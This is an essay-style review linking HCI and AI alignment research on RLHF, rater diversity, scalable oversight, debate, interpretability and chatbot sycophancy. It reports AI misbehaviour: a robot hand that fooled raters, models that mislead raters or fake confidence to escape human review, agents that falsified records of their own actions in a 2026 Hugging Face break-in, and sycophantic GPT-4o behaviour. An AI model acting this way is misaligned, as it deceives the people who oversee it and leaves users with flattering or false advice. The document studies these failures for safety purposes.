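In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks whose goals nobody could write as a formula. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, which asked how a system could learn from a small number of human judgments. In the 2017 experiments, agents played video games and moved simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first scored highly.

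With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight robot tasks, although the agents had no access to the true score. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. They estimated that five hours of rating for a typical game would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

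Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learned to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
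3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the model produced in the first step.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. InstructGPT made up facts roughly half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, but was no less biased on two standard tests.

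The second step turns choices into scores. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Suppose the clinic's chatbot can tell the woman with chest pain either that she has probably strained a muscle or that she should call an ambulance. If the reassuring answer scores 2 and the urgent one scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the reassuring answer is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If a rater chooses the urgent answer, training moves the two scores closer together. If seven in ten raters choose the reassuring answer, the scores fit best when they differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

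That gap would be the same whether all ten raters were unsure, or seven always preferred the reassuring answer and the other three, perhaps because they had seen a heart attack, never did. The formula does not distinguish error from principled disagreement. The third step then magnifies the majority's preference. OpenAI multiplied the penalty for moving away from the first model by only 0.02. If that model was equally likely to give either answer, the theoretically optimal model would give the reassuring one exp(0.85 / 0.02) times as often as the other, a ratio of more than a billion billion to one. Real training stops far short of this optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

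### Whether the HCI work received credit

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," Christiano and colleagues give some credit to human-computer interaction research. They cite three works by Knox, including a 2013 paper from the Intelligent User Interfaces conference, and say that his TAMER framework also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings. They cite one CHI paper, about evolving pictures collaboratively. They name machine-learning papers as their closest models, which seems fair because those papers had already used comparisons to train agents.

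"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits earlier algorithms for learning from people but cites few of the studies of how people teach. It does not cite Fails and Olsen, the 2014 review, or the studies of the cake-baking and questioning robots. The researchers had to work out some of how people teach for themselves. They found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, and that raters need a while just to understand a very short clip. Asking for comparisons also avoids the problem with the frog, because a rater who praises everything still has to say which clip is better.

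The 2022 reference list contains no paper from CHI, CSCW, UIST or IUI, and it no longer includes Knox. It does include two FAccT papers, one of them "Stochastic Parrots", and one from AIES. Papers often drop earlier sources this way, and a reader could still find Knox through the 2017 paper, which Ouyang and colleagues cite. Two reference lists also can't represent a whole field. But OpenAI's researchers evidently knew HCI had something to offer, because they call designing better tools for raters "an interesting human-computer interaction problem" and leave it to future work.

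### The people who supplied the ratings

In the HCI studies, researchers observed the person and the system together. RLHF researchers use the person's choices as input and mostly measure the model. Amershi and colleagues had described this difference in 2014, writing that machine-learning researchers often respond to unreliable answers by building algorithms that tolerate them, while HCI researchers try to help people give better ones. The 2017 method takes the first approach by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the reason. When one simulated robot learned unevenly, Christiano and colleagues explained that a contractor had departed from the usual rating schedule, and said no more about the contractor.

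OpenAI did collect some information about its raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports a survey of 21 raters from an earlier project, which found that they were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, published two years later, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about half were Southeast Asian, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older.

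The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers on a screening test, which could have hidden some disagreement. But a second group, hired without the test, agreed with one another slightly more often (77%) and liked InstructGPT about as much. This is reasonable evidence that the model wasn't merely fitted to the first group's tastes. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

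The data do not show why raters still disagreed, or on which prompts, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. The raters had not written the prompts and could not see how anyone would use the answers. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged most of this in a section called "Who are we aligning to?" They say the model follows the preferences of its contractors, its researchers and OpenAI's customers, and they do not claim these are the right people. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when an answer mainly affects that group. The alignment community therefore understood the problem early, but this method did not solve it.

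A single rating also can't record how people's wishes change as they use a system. OpenAI could repeat the second and third steps, and the 2017 experiments had shown why repetition helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. But they collected new comparisons because the agent's behaviour had changed, whereas the Wekinator studies had shown that people's goals change too.

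### Attempts to put the people back

In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset that restores some of what the early datasets left out by linking each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose the topics, so they judged answers to their own questions. Kirk and colleagues found that the choice of participants affects which models rank highest. However, almost all the conversations were in English, and recruiting through an online platform leaves out people who don't use one. PRISM won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, so at least some machine-learning researchers valued a study of raters.

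In Collective Constitutional AI, the project that Deep Ganguli presented at Stanford in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,094 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers left out statements on which the participants' main opinion groups disagreed, so this method, too, handled disagreement partly by removing it. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting rules and another on its own rules, using a method in which an AI system applies the written rules in place of many human ratings. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and the two models did equally well at language and mathematics. The organisers published the work at FAccT in 2024.

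Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to preserve human disagreement in the model. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's outlook on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

This suits questions of value better than questions of fact. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss religion, a model that can serve several groups is an improvement. The raters in the chest-pain example disagree because some recognise a heart attack and others do not. Reproducing their seven-to-three split would give most patients the wrong advice. PRISM's profiles might help researchers distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, but only if someone had asked what each rater knew about the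 subject.

### Alignment during use

HCI researchers have also proposed moving part of alignment from training to use. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) propose a kind of alignment for each of the three steps of any exchange with a computer: a person gives an instruction, the machine processes it, and the person assesses the result.

Specification alignment means users can say what they want and check that the system has interpreted it correctly. A programming assistant asked for a to-do list app might first describe the app it will write. Process alignment means users can influence how the system does the work. A neural network's actual process may make no sense to them, so Terry and colleagues suggest a "surrogate process", a simplified version that people can edit, such as an outline of the program in plain language. Evaluation support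 helps users understand and check the result, for example by running the new program where it can do no damage.

At the clinic, the chatbot could repeat the woman's symptoms back to her, and she could correct them or ask it to follow a particular medical guideline. Evaluation support is harder to provide, because a patient cannot check a diagnosis as easily as a user can see whether a picture looks right. Terry and colleagues recognise that checking may be very difficult even for experts. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and still could not certify all of its calculations.

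In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues extend the idea beyond single exchanges. They reviewed over 400 papers, most published between January 2019 and January 2024, and argue that research often treats alignment as a static, one-way task in which researchers find out what people want and fit the system to it. In their alternative, developers align AI with people, while people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. Each process affects the other over time.

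The review also distinguishes six things an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. The woman with chest pain may prefer reassurance, but if she were fully informed, she would want to be told to call an ambulance. Ratings from people who know no more than she does capture only the preference for reassurance. Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal, but admit that it is hard to specify which values and who should select them. They found that research often overlooks values such as loyalty and environmental protection.

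Shen and colleagues mean "aligning humans to AI" to include criticism and resistance, though the phrase can sound like a request that people put up with whatever companies sell them. Adaptation is not always good for people. Therac-25 operators adapted to the machine's constant stops by learning to press "P".

The proposal has attracted researchers from more than one field. The review's team came from HCI, language processing, machine learning and other disciplines, and Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris worked on both the review and the 2023 paper. Researchers have since held meetings on bidirectional alignment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and at CHI in 2025 and 2026.

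*SPEAR*, published in October 2026, argues that the design of an interaction can itself be a way to align a system. It criticizes alignment work for often reducing people to labels, rankings, demonstrations or evaluations, and proposes treating them as collaborators who adapt along with the system. Alignment would then be a kind of co-construction, in which users and developers work out what a system should do while people are using it. *SPEAR* draws on both traditions, citing the 2017 paper on preferences and Horvitz's 1999 principles.

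### Gilbert's claim and the question of incentives

Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan thinks a new name may be unnecessary. His *HCC Is All You Need* treats "sensible" alignment as part of human-centred computing. Researchers in that field have spent more than 40 years asking who the people are, how to find out what they want, how stable their wishes are and whether they can help with the design. Gilbert counts FAccT among the field's conferences, so his claim also covers much of responsible AI.

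He also states the argument as an equation, joking that he does so "to observe norms". By this equation, any AI system that minimises a loss summed over everything people want belongs to human-centred computing. This is a plausible description of the goal, but it assumes a loss function and a complete account of what people want, which both fields have trouble obtaining. The two fields can also share a goal without sharing a method. The 2017 and 2022 papers showed how to train a language model with billions of parameters, which the Crayons and TAMER studies had not done. Gilbert's questions are still the ones that OpenAI's researchers left open when they asked whom they were aligning to.

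In a blog post, Jessica doubted that machine-learning researchers had much incentive to listen to HCI. She thinks that taking users' needs seriously from the start could mean rethinking almost everything about a model that people use directly. That would be difficult for a team preparing to release a model. A commenter replied that large companies, especially in regulated industries, have growing reasons to review how their systems might harm people. The commenter had also seen users quickly forget warnings to check a model's output. Jessica doubted that a supplier could change this if users had no reason of their own to check.

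On this evidence, incentives explain the history better than ignorance does. OpenAI's researchers knew in 2022 that using a single rater for most comparisons was a weakness, and they said they did it because of cost.

### Models that mislead their raters

Training on approval can make a model sycophantic, as in the clinic example. More generally, it can favour any answer that looks better than it is, even without any intent to deceive.

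Better conditions for raters can sometimes keep training from favouring wrong answers. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a wrong but reassuring one. Those who notice the error always choose the accurate answer, and 80% of the rest choose the reassuring one. If 30% of raters notice the error, raters choose the wrong answer in 0.7 × 80% = 56% of comparisons, and training favours it. If better conditions raise the share who notice to 40%, raters choose the wrong answer in only 48% of comparisons, and training favours the accurate one.

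When OpenAI announced its method for learning from human preferences in 2017, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by changing the display, as an HCI researcher might have suggested. They added lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

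But the researchers could add the right lines only because they had realised that the hand was not holding anything. The HCI proposals help less when nobody has noticed the error. Terry and colleagues say that they give limited coverage to deceptive AI and to systems that exploit badly specified goals. Shen and colleagues list such exploitation among the main challenges, along with supervising tasks that people cannot easily check. They hope that people will identify risky intentions as they interact with a system, but people can do this only if the intentions are visible. Jessica makes the related point that showing users several versions of a model's answer doesn't help much if every version contains the same misinformation.

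More representative raters do not solve this problem either. If no one can detect an error, collecting ratings from 75 countries will only give a more precise estimate of how much people like the wrong answer.

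## Human oversight: two separate lines of experiments

Training on people's judgements works only if people can recognise a bad answer. HCI and alignment researchers have both tested how well people recognise bad answers, mostly in separate experiments with different kinds of AI system. HCI researchers took the question from earlier studies of control rooms and cockpits. Alignment researchers came to it through scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*.

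### From control rooms to AI advice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and their skills fade without practice. The operator of a very reliable machine may therefore be badly prepared for its rare failures.

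In "Humans and Automation" (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (ignoring it when it would help). The way the Therac-25's operators treated its warnings was close to disuse.

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people avoid both mistakes with AI advice, since a person who can see a system's reasons should be able to reject bad ones. Early studies seemed encouraging because people did better with an explained recommendation than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies did better alone than people did with its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

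Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

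The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose the AI is right in 84 cases out of 100, and explanations raise people's accuracy by one percentage point in those cases but lower it by five points in the other 16. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but people miss more of the errors they were there to catch. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes without help.

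Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

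When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the interfaces that made people think, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so these interfaces recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. People also found them more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer preference could easily choose the more dangerous one, much as AECL did when it added the return-key shortcut.

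### Non-experts supervising a language model

Unlike HCI researchers, alignment researchers most wanted to supervise systems that did not yet exist. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) adopted a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. One of the paper's examples, similar to the clinic's problem, is whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

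The researchers ran a simpler experiment, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with one of Anthropic's models, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the best automatic method scored 66%. On questions about a story that they had only five minutes to consult, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model alone scored 67%.

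Those results come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten but left out the best performer on each task because both, working unaided, outperformed the model, which did not fit the design. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a system that knows more than any expert. Participants sometimes accepted a plausible claim from the model and, as a result, confidently gave a wrong answer.

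Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the success on exam questions. People may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four choices on the rest. They would score

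0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57%,

which matches their unaided score. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they do not know, and the model is right 57% of the time, as it was when simply asked, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%.

This assumes the model does equally well on questions people cannot answer. It requires no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and the benefit shrinks as models acquire all of their supervisors' knowledge.

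Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects few participants knew: surgery or medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first experiment, 192 people scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

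In the second experiment, which gave people better conditions, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They scored between 73% and 74%, and a small comparison group with no AI scored 73%. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who checks five claims in a wrong answer and finds four of them true may be reassured.

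These results agree with HCI research. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the AI, but scalable oversight is meant for situations where the AI is better.

### Debate between two models

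In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who knows less than either debater could still find the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the stories, but software showed the judges which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

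Two later studies deliberately included judges with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited a balance of people with right and wrong general beliefs about them.

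| Study | Human judges | Accuracy without or before AI arguments | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 63% (debate), 61% (adviser) | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 in five experiments | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 58% | 49% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, but its benefit was much smaller in the two without a hidden text. The story experiment was unusually favourable to debate, because a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story and judges could trust the marks showing which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such marks, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over the adviser was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only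 5 among sceptics, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 2026 result needs the most caution. Its questions had two possible answers, so judges who began at 41% accuracy would have gained about nine points by guessing at random. Only the remaining eight points or so suggest that they learned something from the debate. Discussing the debate with other people did not help further, but combining judges' separate votes did. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy improved from 46% to 65%.

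The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because someone who always trusts an adviser that is wrong half the time will score 50%. Someone who always trusts a real chatbot may score far higher. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed people who consulted a modern model arguing for its own best answer.

Companies may prefer AI judges because they are cheaper. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to produce training rewards, not mainly as help for people. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. They see a reason for concern about fully automated oversight. But even then, Claude was right far more often than the human judges, so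 the experiment is better evidence that debate helps people than that people make better judges than AI.

### Rare errors and dishonest advice

HCI and alignment researchers separately had the idea of showing people arguments for two competing answers. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants saw highlighted words supporting each of the two most likely answers, which is a one-round debate. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow bad advice than explaining only the AI's answer did, but it also helped them less when the advice was right. Recchia and colleagues found a similar advantage in showing people arguments on both sides. Their participants did better when the model was wrong, although overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Designers of debate experiments could have learned from the earlier work to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases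 where it is wrong.

Alignment researchers could also have learned from the finding that people do worse when they see the AI's answer before trying the question. Bowman and colleagues called Bansal's study, which includes this lesson, "especially relevant" and noted that their own participants seemed to have rediscovered it. Rahman, Carro and their colleagues asked judges to commit to an answer before any AI spoke, mainly to measure how much the judges changed their minds. Buçinca and colleagues had used the same step as a safeguard. This step cannot explain debate's advantage, because people who consulted a single adviser also answered first and did not improve, but it may have made both groups more careful than ordinary users.

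Neither community's recent experiments resemble the job Bainbridge described. The AI was wrong on 16% to 35% of Bansal's questions, a quarter of Buçinca's and Recchia's, and in half of the debate studies' single-adviser sessions. Suppose a nurse at the clinic checks 200 chatbot replies a day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. The nurse will see about one dangerous reply in a five-day week, among about a thousand harmless ones. Experiments in which people closely examine a few questions, knowing that many of the answers are wrong, will probably overestimate how often the nurse would catch it. In a related criticism, Bo and colleagues say that oversight research treats participants as parts of the evaluation pipeline. Such research would leave out the nurse's boredom and workload, which may affect whether the patient goes to hospital.

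HCI researchers mostly studied systems that made honest mistakes. Buçinca's simulated AI failed to recognise some ingredients, but it did not choose its errors to escape notice or adjust its explanations to the reader. Alignment researchers expected AI systems to do both. Khan and colleagues selected the arguments most likely to persuade, and found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser grew more persuasive. An interface that works with today's adviser could therefore fail with a more persuasive one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sometimes falsified records of their own actions, so designers can no longer treat deliberate deception as hypothetical.

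The alignment experiments have a similar weakness, because researchers told the models to defend wrong answers. Khan and colleagues point out that their models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. A model with its own reason to mislead might also argue badly on purpose when assigned the right answer.

### Experiments that use both literatures

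By 2025 some alignment researchers were describing oversight as an HCI problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that helping people work well with AI assistants can be viewed as an HCI problem, and warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues put the idea into practice at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which cites Parasuraman and Riley, Bansal, and Buçinca as well as the debate experiments.

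Jain and colleagues compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They gave people only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. This division of work resembles Horvitz's 1999 rule for when software should act and when it should ask.

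On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help from the AI. When people saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and relevant quotations, they improved without adopting the AI's mistakes, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

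This is the best evidence so far that the two literatures are more useful together. An alignment team had a practical problem, used HCI's measure of over-reliance to compare solutions, and found one that did better than either the AI or people alone. But as people improved with practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. A company would need to repeat the test as its staff and models changed.

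The method also leaves many errors unchecked. Of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 were in the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was high, which no person would check. A system that was confidently wrong, or that could fake confidence, would avoid human review. The same AI also selects the quotations, so it could mislead people by choosing them selectively. Debate might help, because an opposing system would have a reason to produce the quotation that the first one left out.

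### Explanation and interpretability

Researchers in explainable AI and interpretability both try to show why a model gave an answer, but usually for different audiences. HCI researchers ask whether an explanation helps a user decide, while interpretability researchers in the alignment community want to know what is happening inside the network, partly in case the model's own explanation is false. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI*, for example, connects explainability with the safety of people who use a system, but raises interpretability as a possible defence against attacks on language models.

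An explanation can help its readers without being true of the model, or be true without helping them. In Bansal and colleagues' study, some explanations came from software that estimated which words had influenced the model. For others, one of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase for each answer without reference to the model's workings. People's final accuracy was about the same with either kind. Experiments like this measure how readers respond to an explanation, not whether it is true of the model. An interpretability researcher can test whether it is true by changing something inside the network and seeing if the answer changes as the explanation predicts, but this does not show whether a busy reviewer would understand the result.

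The two fields' problems have recently become more similar. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards translating a network's internal activity into text. Text is much easier to read than a table of that activity, but readable explanations don't always stop people from accepting wrong answers, as Bansal's participants sometimes did.

A reviewer might accept a fluent but wrong translation because it sounds like a reason. Researchers could measure this by mixing false translations with accurate ones and counting how many false ones reviewers accept, as HCI researchers already do with wrong advice.

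## Chatbot flattery and emotional reliance as safety problems

People can find it even harder to catch a bad answer when it flatters them. Alignment researchers treat sycophancy mainly as a fault that training on approval can produce in a model, while HCI researchers study its effect on users. Both concerns applied to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Around that time, researchers began to publish large experiments on how weeks of conversation with a chatbot, or a few minutes of its flattery, affect people.

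### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

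OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company trains its models with several reward signals. Some score an answer for correctness or safety, and others for whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

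A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, training favours flattery when

0.8 + 0.9*w* > 1.0 + 0.2*w*,

which means when *w* is above about 0.29. A new signal with less than a third of the main one's weight can therefore reverse the ranking. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

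Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

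In another example of Goodhart's law, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI had just added to training. The testers who noticed something did so by talking to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". HCI researchers have spent decades making such observation more systematic.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, might let volunteers try some models early, and would publish known limitations with each update. It also admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work, and that its research on emotional reliance, including a study published only a month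 earlier, was not yet part of the release process.

### Trials lasting four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI and seven at the MIT Media Lab, including Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents in the 1997 debate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

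People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may not have caused the loneliness, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

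Text users told the chatbot more about themselves than voice users did and became slightly more dependent on it, contrary to a common assumption about humanlike design. The largest difference was 0.11 points on a five-point scale. It also depends on a statistical adjustment for time spent, and people with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. The voice probably caused some of that extra time, so adjusting for it weakens the protection that random assignment normally gives against a misleading comparison.

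Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They worked mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they borrowed a technique from interpretability research. A steering vector, *v*, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. Adding a multiple of it to the activity *h*,

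*h*′ = *h* + *λv*,

strengthens the trait when *λ* is positive and suppresses it when *λ* is negative. Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for seeking a relationship with the user, through jokes, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and the like. They then made five versions of one of Meta's Llama models, with *λ* between −1 and 1, and gave them to people much as a pharmacologist gives different doses of a drug.

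In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster for them than for other users. Their sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health.

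Kirk and colleagues compare this to other habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The comparison needs some caution, because the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of the rise may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

Their results also help explain OpenAI's mistake. The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first but no more helpful, so anyone who judged them on one conversation would have overestimated how much people would like them a month later. Contractors who compare single answers to train a chatbot are in the same position, and a benchmark that scores isolated replies would also miss the decline. Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, and the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one with *λ* at about 0.28. Companies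 that adjust their models to please users may therefore settle near the level that also creates the most attachment.

### How flattery affects judgement

Other researchers studied how people respond to a chatbot's approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), included two experiments, and the expanded version in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included three. The team came from computer science, psychology and HCI.

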